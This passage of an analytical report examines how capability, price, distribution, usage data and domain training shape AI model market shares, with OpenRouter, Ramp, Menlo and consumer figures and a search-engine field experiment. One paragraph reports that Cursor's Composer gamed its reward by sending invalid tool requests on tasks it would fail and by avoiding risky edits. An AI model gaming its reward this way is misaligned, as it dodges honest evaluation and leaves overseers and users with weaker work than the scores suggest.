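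A typical frontier version has a share, s, of 1.6%. It therefore loses share at a rate of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78 log points a year, which is a 94% loss. The yardstick method, which does not use θ or g, gives 2.56 log points, or 92%. A developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would start to lose share at 2.07 log points a year. At that pace, it would lose 87% of its share in a year.

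The formula also predicts that shares should fall faster in uses where buyers care more about capability.

| Use | θ | Predicted weeks for share to halve | Measured weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.03 | 12 | 9 |
| Finance | 2.20 | 15 | 19 |
| Technology | 2.06 | 17 | 14 |
| Translation | 1.83 | 22 | No decline |
| Science | 1.73 | 18 | 15 |
| Health | 1.59 | 22 | 38 |
| Legal | 1.51 | 26 | 22 |
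| Trivia | 0.54 | 63 | 37 |

Translation is the clearest case of a capability lead failing to win market share quickly. New model versions kept gaining translation users for most of their first year. In 2026, the average translation token came from a version about 25 weeks old, compared with nine weeks in programming. A translator whose current model already works well has little reason to test every new one.

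To test the formula on new data, Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimated θ for each use from records ending in May 2025, then measured the decline of versions released later. If the predicted and measured rates matched perfectly, the slope would be 1. It was 1.03, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.38, and the correlation across the twelve uses was 0.74. This is good evidence that the differences in θ between uses are real. The test was not quite a forecast, because the predictions still used the later period's growth in capability. When the growth figure also came from the earlier period, the slope was 1.38, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.22, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

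Individual releases fit the model less well. The share an incumbent lost over eight weeks was unrelated to the newcomer's capability or the share it won, although a better new AI model should take more from existing ones. Zhang, Zhang and Xu think overlapping releases hide the effect, since an average of three comparable models arrived in each eight-week window.

### Later buyers and buyers elsewhere

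Capability may have come to matter less on OpenRouter. In a simpler version of the regression, θ was 3.19 up to May 2025 and 2.56 afterwards, which would lower a one-year leader's share against ten rivals from 71% to 56%. Zhang, Zhang and Xu treat the drop as real and suggest that buyers increasingly concentrated on a few frontier models of similar capability. The spread in capability among the five most used versions did shrink, from 0.40 to 0.28 standard deviations. But the two estimates of θ have standard errors of 0.68 and 0.30, so the drop could also be due to chance.

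A bigger concern is that OpenRouter's customers may not resemble other buyers. Nagle and Yue (2025) put the platform at just under 1% of the market for running language models. Switching is easy on OpenRouter, yet half of the eventual response to a new release still takes about five and a half weeks. Switching takes more work at most companies, which may need to repeat security reviews, rewrite instructions and test the new model on their own work.

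Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, keep some users long after better versions appear. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found Qwen2.5-72B still visibly in use after Alibaba had released later Qwen models. A likely reason is that a model that has passed a company's tests is a safe choice, although a single snapshot of use cannot confirm this.

Survey figures in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) suggest that large organisations are slow to change AI suppliers. Only 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Suppose a new supplier has a one-year lead that would win 61% of buyers who were free to choose. If only 11% of the market is open to changing supplier each year, the newcomer gains about 7% of the market in its first year, and by then its rivals have had a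 year to catch up. An established leader benefits from the same delay, since it can fall behind for a few months and still have most of its customers when its next model is ready.

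## Which models people and firms use and pay for

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, but neither was among the four models that developers used most on OpenRouter, according to its *LLM Rankings* with data to 7 December. The top three were low-cost "Flash" models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth.

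That ranking is based on token counts. A cheap model has a larger share of tokens than of spending, and an assistant that people open many times a day has a larger share of sessions than of users. Developers, companies and consumers also choose differently, so a supplier can lead in one group and be far behind in another.

### Developers

The 2025 study by Demirer and colleagues covers OpenRouter's users, who are mostly young companies building apps, and customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, who are more likely to be established firms. Demirer and colleagues' 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only OpenRouter data and reports the same patterns in prices and turnover.

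The leading company on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. Anthropic had up to 50% of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% around the middle, and xAI, the maker of Grok, gained a large share from late August. Individual models were replaced even faster. The ten most used models in December had about 60% of tokens between them, and none had been on sale in February. But a few companies had most of the market throughout the year. The largest held between 25% and 50% of tokens, and the second largest between 15% and 30%.

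Some of this turnover had little to do with capability. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, gained a very large share of use within a week of its release. xAI had made deals with coding applications and subsidised the price, and one popular application, Roo Code, offered the model free. Use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend, so xAI seems to have attracted new use rather than taken its rivals' customers. The rivals' shares fell because total use had grown.

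Most demand was for models well below the frontier. In December 2025 the best model scored just over 0.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, but nine in ten tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. The median token came from a model scoring 0.44, up from 0.30 in January. The journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, interprets this rise as firms using lower prices to buy better AI, not just cheaper AI.

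The models in use were further behind in some kinds of work than in others. In the month to 6 December 2025, their average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The prices developers paid are harder to explain. They paid the most, $1.40 per million input tokens, for search engine optimisation, which means writing web pages to rank well in search results. For legal work they paid $0.16, slightly less than for translation. Either many legal tasks are simple, or developers don't choose models mainly by how serious a mistake would be.

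A supplier can also dominate a use without having the best model. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. Translation used the least capable models of any category but scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers. Programming, which used the most capable models, scored between 3,000 and 5,000.

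In the Azure records, which end in June 2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% over two years. But most of the firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly trying out alternatives rather than matching a different model to each task. Many firms hardly divide their work among models, which limits what a perfect router could save in practice. However, Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the records would overstate how much a firm relied on one model if it also used Claude through another cloud.

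### The rise of open-weight models

Despite their 90% discount, open-weight models had about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share rose to 45% in August, above the 30% ceiling given in the 2025 study's introduction, and was back at 25% in December. *State of AI*, which OpenRouter wrote with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz at the end of that year, put the "equilibrium" share at roughly 30%.

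OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models overtook closed models in that period, rising from 31% of tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Total weekly use rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion, so use of closed models still grew about fifteenfold, while use of open-weight models grew more than a hundredfold.

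Closed models still received 74% of the spending. If they had 22% of the tokens, the average closed token cost about ten times as much as the average open one. With an overall average of $0.14 per million paid tokens, that is around 47 cents per million for closed models and 5 cents for open ones. These figures are rough because the token shares may include free use.

| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models |
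|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78% | 22% |
| Share of spending | Just over a quarter | Nearly three-quarters |

OpenRouter attributes the change to agents and to better open models. Software that behaves like an agent, calling tools and sending requests in quick succession, accounted for 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In January and February, only a few developers had models that did this work well. Open-weight models became good enough later in the year, and agents then moved to them in large numbers. This fits the idea that each job has a minimum capability, below which a model gets almost none of the work and above which price matters much more.

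Agents also make token counts an odd measure of popularity. At each step, an agent usually resends the model its earlier instructions, files and results. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person, and input made up 99% of the agents' tokens. In November, agents made only 21% of requests. A model can therefore lead the token ranking mainly because agents repeatedly send it the same long inputs.

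The average price of paid tokens on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes only 28% of the fall to developers moving from closed models to cheaper open-weight ones. It attributes 33% to the reuse of stored input, which is much cheaper than new input, and 16% to a larger proportion of input tokens. Average prices on the platform had stayed fairly level in 2025, though those figures leave out discounts for stored input.

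Seven of the ten largest open-weight developers by use are Chinese, and they account for 83% of open-weight tokens. American companies use these models too. Park (2026), citing a CNBC investigation, reports that Chinese models' share of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter was at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 and peaked at 46% by the middle of the year. It had averaged 11% over the previous twelve months. Price is an obvious attraction, since DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.00.

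The gains have gone disproportionately to one cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has come closer than any other so far to dominating OpenRouter. At the end of 2025, no open model consistently had more than about a quarter of open-weight tokens. A year later, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, six times as many as the model in second place. That was down 28%. If the drop was from the previous week, this version processed about 108 trillion tokens in that earlier week, which would be more than two-fifths of all tokens on OpenRouter and over half of the open-weight total. The most used model a year earlier, Grok 4.1 Fast, had 12% of all tokens.

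Its position may not last either. Another edition of OpenRouter's rankings, from some time after July, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna first. The leader in spending can change too. On 30 November, Google's models took in more money than Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), but a single day is too short to show a lasting change.

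OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu estimate in *AI Premium* that its data cover about 2% of the tokens used worldwide each month, slightly more than Nagle and Yue's estimate of its market share. The platform is most useful to developers who want to compare models or change them often. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, in which case its usage doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data.

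### Businesses

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for other firms, can see what its customers buy from any vendor. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for any AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

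Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed.

| Month in 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, as first published | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
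| May, as reported in August | 41% | 39% | 2 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

The jump between the first two rows probably reflects a change in Ramp's sample or method rather than real growth. Real growth would have meant that both companies gained more than six percentage points in one month, in a year when overall adoption usually rose by a point or less a month. Ramp also revises earlier figures when late transactions arrive. The gap between the companies is therefore more reliable than the growth of either one.

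Anthropic's adoption rose 3.8 points in April and OpenAI's fell 2.9, even though Ramp described frequent outages, limits on use and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's answers. Ramp also pointed out that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply. Perhaps firms were responding to the reputation Claude had earned over the winter, or were still carrying out decisions they had made before the trouble began.

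Many firms pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of the businesses in its sample bought some AI product in October. The shares that paid each of the two suppliers add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all businesses in the sample must have paid both. That is half of the firms that bought AI and nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers, so for most of those customers Claude did not replace ChatGPT. A firm that pays both may still rely mainly on one, as most firms in the Azure data did.

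The number of paying firms is also a poor measure of revenue. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm spent $16.32. A typical firm in the top group therefore spends as much as 625 median firms of the same size. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. These businesses are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A supplier could have by far the most paying firms and still earn less than a rival with a few dozen of these customers.

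### Paying for the frontier

Ramp also tracks how much of its customers' spending and use goes to each supplier's best models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put frontier models, such as Opus, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, at 45% of tokens. That share was down from as high as 53% earlier in August but still above its level at the start of July.

Some companies told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff because it performed well enough. The effective price of a million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices. Weak demand for Claude Fable 5, the expensive model that Anthropic had launched that summer, also suggested that there was a limit to what businesses would pay.

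Most of the growth in volume went to standard models from established developers, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models from the share of AI-buying businesses that pay for a routing platform. That share was only 6.4%, and some of those firms will have used the platforms to reach closed models. When businesses in this group of AI buyers decide that they don't need the best model, they usually buy a cheaper one from the same developer. A leading developer that also sells cheaper models can therefore keep customers who don't need its best one.

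The frontier models Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's Astra took 69.5% of Ramp customers' model spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. If their token share was still about 45%, their tokens cost roughly 2.8 times as much as other tokens on average. That price difference is far smaller than the tenfold one between closed and open models on OpenRouter, mainly because few of Ramp's customers buy the cheapest models.

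Which departments spend on AI may matter more than the month-to-month changes. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects support chatbots to rely on cheaper, faster models, so frontier models' share could shrink as AI spreads to more kinds of work, even if engineers keep using the same models.

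A third supplier, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is also growing without leading the capability rankings. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid it, 2.2 percentage points more than in September. Kharazian credits good execution in coding, a popular consumer agent and a large supply of computing power.

### Large enterprises

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) covers bigger spenders, estimating how much enterprises spend on model APIs. Anthropic leads in these estimates, and Menlo has a financial interest in the report because it invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

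| Share of enterprise API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

The market became more concentrated between 2025 and 2026. The three named companies alone contribute about 2,770 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index in 2025 and 4,070 in 2026. That is equivalent to a market with between three and four equal-sized suppliers in 2025, and between two and three in 2026. Menlo's summary is that spending goes to more capable models.

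The two companies with the highest-scoring models have the two largest shares, but the rest of the table tracks scores less closely. Google's share fell by more than half in a year when its models stayed close to the frontier and, for a time, looked like the best available. OpenAI and Anthropic were only a few points apart on the Epoch index in the autumn of 2026, yet Anthropic had nearly twice OpenAI's share of spending. Anthropic's slightly higher scores in software engineering may explain some of that gap, because coding applications accounted for $34 billion of the $77.3 billion that enterprises spent on AI applications, and demand responds most strongly to capability in programming.

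Open-weight models had 19% of enterprise use in 2026, up from 11%, but only 4% of spending. Those figures imply that closed models cost between five and six times as much per unit of use. The 19% share is far below OpenRouter's 78%, but both numbers could be right. Large firms have contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud company, and their use doesn't pass through OpenRouter. A survey may also miss experiments that developers run without telling the person who answers it.

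Weaker rivals also grew in the market where the leaders did best. Revenue from the AI laboratories' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Revenue from all other coding products grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, although their share of the market dropped sharply. Many of these products depend on the laboratories' models, so their sales partly add to the leaders' revenue rather than compete with it.

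### Consumers

Two 2026 estimates of ChatGPT's global share of the consumer assistant market seem to contradict each other. The research firm Sensor Tower put it at 46.4% at the end of May (*ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*, Tech Newsday, 2026). Graphite, another research firm, put it at more than 81% in September (*Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, EconoTimes, 2026).

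Sensor Tower counts monthly users: ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion, Google's Gemini had 662 million (27.7%), and Claude had 245 million (10.3%). These shares imply a total of about 2.4 billion, which is the sum of the assistants' separate user counts, so anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is probably counted twice. Someone who opens Gemini once a month adds as much to its share as someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a day adds to ChatGPT's.

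Graphite counts sessions, combining website visits with uses of the mobile apps. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of about 76 billion sessions across six chatbots, and no rival reached 10%. If ChatGPT has a share u of the users, and its users open it f times as often as other assistants' users open theirs, its share of sessions is

uf / (uf + 1 − u)

With u = 0.464, the result is 81% when f is about 4.9, so the two estimates are consistent if ChatGPT's users open it roughly five times as often as users of other assistants open theirs. Session and user counts imply about 56 sessions per user each month for ChatGPT and about 11 for all the other assistants together. Five is only a rough figure, because the data are from different months and may cover different rivals, but heavier use by ChatGPT's users could explain the whole difference between the two estimates.

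Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to about 27%. These figures exclude mobile apps, which accounted for 83% of AI sessions in the last quarter of 2025, according to *AI Is Much Bigger*. If apps still had that share and ChatGPT had 53% of web visits, it would need about 87% of app sessions to reach 81% overall.

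Apptopia, another data company, puts ChatGPT's share of the app market much lower, at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later (Fortune, 2026). Over the same period, Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. These figures are close to Sensor Tower's and probably count users too. Combining the different series would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT's share fell to 46% in May and recovered to 81% by September.

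The user count shows how many people a rival can reach, and Gemini and Claude reach far more than they did in 2025. The session count comes closer to showing which assistant people depend on. Neither count measures spending or includes the use of AI built into other products. For example, Google shows AI-written answers on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, and people who read them have used a Google model without opening Gemini.

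ChatGPT has kept its lead in consumer use through several changes at the top of the capability rankings. Google and then Anthropic each looked like the technical leader for part of the year before Sensor Tower's count, but ChatGPT kept far more users than either. User growth doesn't closely match capability either. Over a year, Meta AI's monthly app users in the United States grew 435% and Claude's grew 349%, while Gemini's grew 31%. DeepSeek, whose models lead the token ranking on OpenRouter, lost 23% of its American app users. An app that starts small needs fewer new users to show a large percentage gain, so Claude's faster growth doesn't mean it gained more people than ChatGPT, which grew 87%.

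Consumers also use several assistants at once. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* (2026) compares switching between assistants to switching between video streaming services. It attributes part of ChatGPT's decline to rivals that already own search engines, office software or operating systems. A user who tries Gemini because it is on a new phone lowers ChatGPT's share in Sensor Tower's data, even if they use ChatGPT as much as before.

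### Share compared with capability

Putting the measures side by side shows how much a supplier's position depends on the customer.

| What the measure counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| US businesses that made a payment, October 2026 (Ramp) | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Assistants' monthly users, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 10.3% | 46.4% | 27.7% |
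| Chatbot sessions, September 2026 (Graphite) | Under 10% | 81% | Under 10% |

Each company sells closely related models to all these customers, so overall capability cannot explain why Anthropic has more than half of one market and a tenth of another. Business spending follows capability most closely, and consumer use follows it least. The link is especially strong for business spending on software engineering, where customers can see whether the code works. Developers on OpenRouter still spend more on closed models, but most of the tokens they use now go to cheap models that are good enough.

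Even the good match between capability and business spending is weak evidence that capability caused the spending pattern. Three suppliers can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in six. Anthropic and OpenAI have also swapped places on the Epoch index with successive releases, so the order of their shares can match the order of their scores one month and not the next, even if no customers switch.

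Market share can also increase capability. A supplier with more paying customers has more money for training and more examples of where its models fail. If Anthropic's revenue from programmers helps it build better programming models, its market share and benchmark scores will rise together even if buyers ignore benchmarks.

New models seldom differ from old ones in capability alone. A release usually also brings publicity and a new price, and often a new application or higher usage limits. Gemini's gains in 2026 came after Google had improved its models and while it was putting them into more of its products. Price and partnerships explain the sudden success of Grok Code Fast 1 better than a breakthrough does, although people usually credit that kind of success to a breakthrough.

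The open-weight share of tokens can also change without any buyer switching models, if agents' share of total use changes. Suppose agents send 90% of their tokens to open-weight models and people send 30% of theirs. If agents account for 20% of all tokens, the open-weight share is 42%. If they grow to 80% of tokens, it is 78%. OpenRouter's report shows that agents did change models in 2026, but some of the rise in the open-weight share must come from this effect if agents favoured open models more than people did.

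Comparisons within one platform avoid some of these problems. Translators and programmers on OpenRouter see the same models at the same list prices, so comparing their choices is better evidence of how much each group values capability than comparing Anthropic's total revenue with Google's. But reputation or the settings of the applications they use could also explain those choices. Demirer and colleagues describe the ideal experiment, in which a random subset of users gets access to a new model. A cloud company or an aggregator could run one during a staged release by randomly choosing which customers get the model first and recording what they stop using.

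## What distribution, data, domain knowledge and trust add

Economists have run a field experiment on a similar question in web search, where the product most people consider better also has far wider distribution. Google has about 90% of the world market and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices. Its share could come from its quality, from being the default, or from both.

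### Distribution

Distributing a product through a browser, phone or office suite can raise its market share even if nobody prefers it, because some people never change default settings and others never try the alternative.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) separated these effects with an experiment on 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom mostly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments. A browser extension recorded participants' searches until two months after the first survey.

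| What Google users were offered | What they did |
|---|---|
| A choice of default search engine, with help in setting it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for 14 days, followed by a free choice | 58% accepted, and 33% of those then chose Bing |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later reminder | 81% accepted, and 46% of those still used Bing two months later |

Asking people to choose a search engine changed almost nothing, so most Google users at least thought they preferred Google. Using Bing had a much larger effect. About 19% of everyone offered the 14-day bonus later chose Bing, sixteen times the share among those who were only asked to choose. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

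The third treatment shows the effect of inattention. Among people who kept using Bing after their two days, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to.

Quality had a surprisingly small effect. For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary search results on every page. They noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, though a fall of up to nine points would also fit the data.

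Allcott and colleagues then used a demand model to estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% without switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about quality. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, so distribution adds to its lead but doesn't explain most of it. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 points but cost consumers $73 each per year, because many would use a search engine they liked less.

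These estimates come from paid survey takers who chose between two free, similar products on desktop computers. A programmer who pays for an AI model has more reason to notice a bad answer, so the result probably applies best to consumer chatbots.

Distribution has helped Google's Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up 54% in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Android phones and Google Search let the company offer Gemini to people who weren't looking for a chatbot. But the models also improved, and one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, topped an AI index, so distribution doesn't explain all of the growth.

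Businesses that compare suppliers responded differently. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of enterprise API spending more than halved while Gemini was gaining those users. Rijo reports that Google's API traffic still grew 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That is about 320 trillion tokens a week, more than all of OpenRouter handled in late November.

Microsoft Copilot is a better test of how much distribution helps a product that users don't already prefer. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and for most of its history it ran on OpenAI's models, so its capability was close to ChatGPT's. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3% of the more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats it had sold to businesses. The usual price of $30 a month per person must explain some of this low uptake. Yet two-fifths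 of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying OpenAI by the autumn, and many of them presumably had Office already.

*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using pay-as-you-go credits rose more than 75% in the quarter to September. That growth rate is hard to interpret without the starting number of customers, and it doesn't show whether employees like the product or their employers simply bought it.

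A more capable model can win some distribution through word of mouth or by helping its maker build better applications. But it cannot quickly gain the billion users that an established company may already have, and the leading models in Andon Labs' trial of new businesses found hardly any customers. A company that owns a distribution channel can rent capability from model makers. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, now presents its products as a way to use many companies' models. If the best model changes every few months, offering many models may be safer than owning one.

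### Data from use

A product can also improve as customers use it. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways this happens. In across-user learning, a company pools data from many customers to improve the product for all of them, as when a search engine uses one person's clicks to decide which pages to show others. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one customer through repeated use, as when an assistant learns how a particular law firm likes its contracts written.

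With across-user learning, more customers provide more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Within-user learning makes each customer harder for a new supplier to win over, because the supplier would have to start learning about that customer from nothing, but it doesn't necessarily improve the product for anyone else.

How much of an advantage the loop gives depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a leader has 90 million users, a rival has 10 million, and quality as a percentage of the maximum is

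Q = 100 × N / (N + 1)

where N is the number of users in millions. The leader's quality is 98.9 and the rival's is 90.9, a gap of eight points. If both companies grow tenfold, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, even though the leader still has nine times as many users. If quality instead rises with the logarithm of N, the gap stays the same as both grow. It widens only if returns to data diminish more slowly than that.

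Search roughly follows the logarithmic curve. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal records to estimate how often people clicked on a result for queries Bing had not seen before. They predict that adding Google's data would raise this rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If Google's data made Bing's collection about nine times as large, in line with their market shares, each doubling would add only about 0.4 percentage points. In their model, sharing the data barely affects market shares, because data improves quality only a little and users respond only a little to quality. They acknowledge that their estimate needs strong assumptions, but the true effect of data would have to be much larger to change this conclusion.

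The second of those links is stronger in parts of the AI market. Programmers on OpenRouter respond more to capability than any other group does, so even a modest improvement from data could attract customers. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding application, tries to get this improvement by training its own model, Composer, on how people use the application.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its model on user interactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model and converts their reactions, such as whether they keep an edit, into rewards. It adjusts the model's weights to favour behaviour that earned higher rewards, checks the new version for regressions and deploys it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

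In live comparisons of Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut waiting time by 10.3%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the differences between successive generations of models.

More use does not help if the company measures the wrong thing. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one to read a file. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to correct the reward in both cases.

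An older Cursor system, Tab, suggests code as the programmer types. Cursor reports that after similar training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and their acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and mostly gained by seeing fewer they didn't want.

The strongest example of within-user learning comes from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Harvey and another company, Engram, trained a small open-weight Qwen model on about 100 million tokens of client matter records from a fictional law firm. Before answering questions, the model explored these records, wrote structured notes and stored part of their content in its weights. This raised the share of grading criteria it met by more than 15% and cut the tokens it used on completed tasks by 58%. The trained model was competitive with leading frontier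 models at a 90% lower cost per query.

However capable it is, a frontier model hasn't been trained on a firm's private files. It can search them on each request, but the smaller model in the experiment had already learned much of what it needed from the records in training. Those records were invented, so the experiment didn't test whether a real firm would allow such training or whether its files would be tidy enough.

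Companies without users can also buy or create data. Harvey trained its main legal model on public legal data, synthetic data and work from paid experts, and says it used no customer data. A competitor with enough money could do something similar. A capable model makes this cheaper because it can write many of the practice tasks itself, but it can't easily produce a record of how real users react. In coding, Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

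Data advantages are often weaker than they look. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that data usually locks customers in less than ordinary network effects like those of a telephone network. They also warn that forcing a leader to share its data can hurt customers. For instance, a leader that has to share what it learns from each new user has less reason to attract new users by cutting its price.

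### Domain knowledge

To write a good report on a company sale, a legal model needs knowledge of the law, and also of which documents matter, how serious each risk is and what a partner would expect to read. Further training of an existing model, called post-training, can teach it these standards if experts can turn them into tasks and grading rules.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark has 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 grading criteria written by experts. In each task, the model receives client documents and an instruction like one from a senior lawyer. A system fully passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open-weight models, tested several systems on 100 of these tasks in partnership with Harvey.

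| System | Tasks fully passed | Average share of criteria met | Cost of 100 tasks | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 86.3% | $75 | $6.80 |
| Kimi K2.6 after legal training | 15 | 87.6% | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | 89.2% | $121 | $10.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 | $50.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 | $68.10 |

Fireworks ran Kimi K2.6 on the benchmark, kept the attempts that scored well against the grading criteria, and trained the model to imitate them. The lawyers' contribution was the criteria, and nobody wrote example answers for the training.

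The trained model is clearly cheaper, at about an eleventh of the price of Opus, but the results don't establish that its quality is higher. It passed one more task than Opus, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of several tasks in a sample of 100. Even the improvement from 11 to 15 could be luck. Opus also met a larger share of the individual criteria.

The cost per passed task excludes the cost of checking which tasks passed. With the trained model, 85 of the 100 documents still had at least one failing, so a lawyer would have to read all 100. Using the trained model instead of Opus saves $8.70 per task, which pays for less than two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If the better average quality of Opus saves the reviewer two minutes per task, Opus costs less overall.

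Combining the two types of model worked better. GLM 5.1 passed 18 tasks for $368 when it did most of the work and could consult Opus, which it did less than once per task on average. In this kind of arrangement, the weaker model handles most of the tokens, but its user still pays for the stronger one.

In August 2026 Harvey introduced a more ambitious legal model, Tenet, built on the newer Kimi K3. Harvey reports that Tenet fully passed nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on the benchmark's private test set, a gain of nine percentage points. On a separate test of 50 contract tasks, it passed 20% more, a gain of two percentage points, or one task.

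The model seems to have learned more about how to do legal work than about law. Its score on the hard questions of a professional reasoning benchmark rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which was not statistically significant. The improvements on longer tasks came from more detailed answers and better citations.

Tenet's training used about 1,750 practice tasks and 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $1.1 million, not including experts and engineers. If the model saved $8.70 per task, as the earlier one did against Opus, recovering that cost would take about 124,000 tasks. A large legal software company can handle that many tasks, but a small law firm probably can't.

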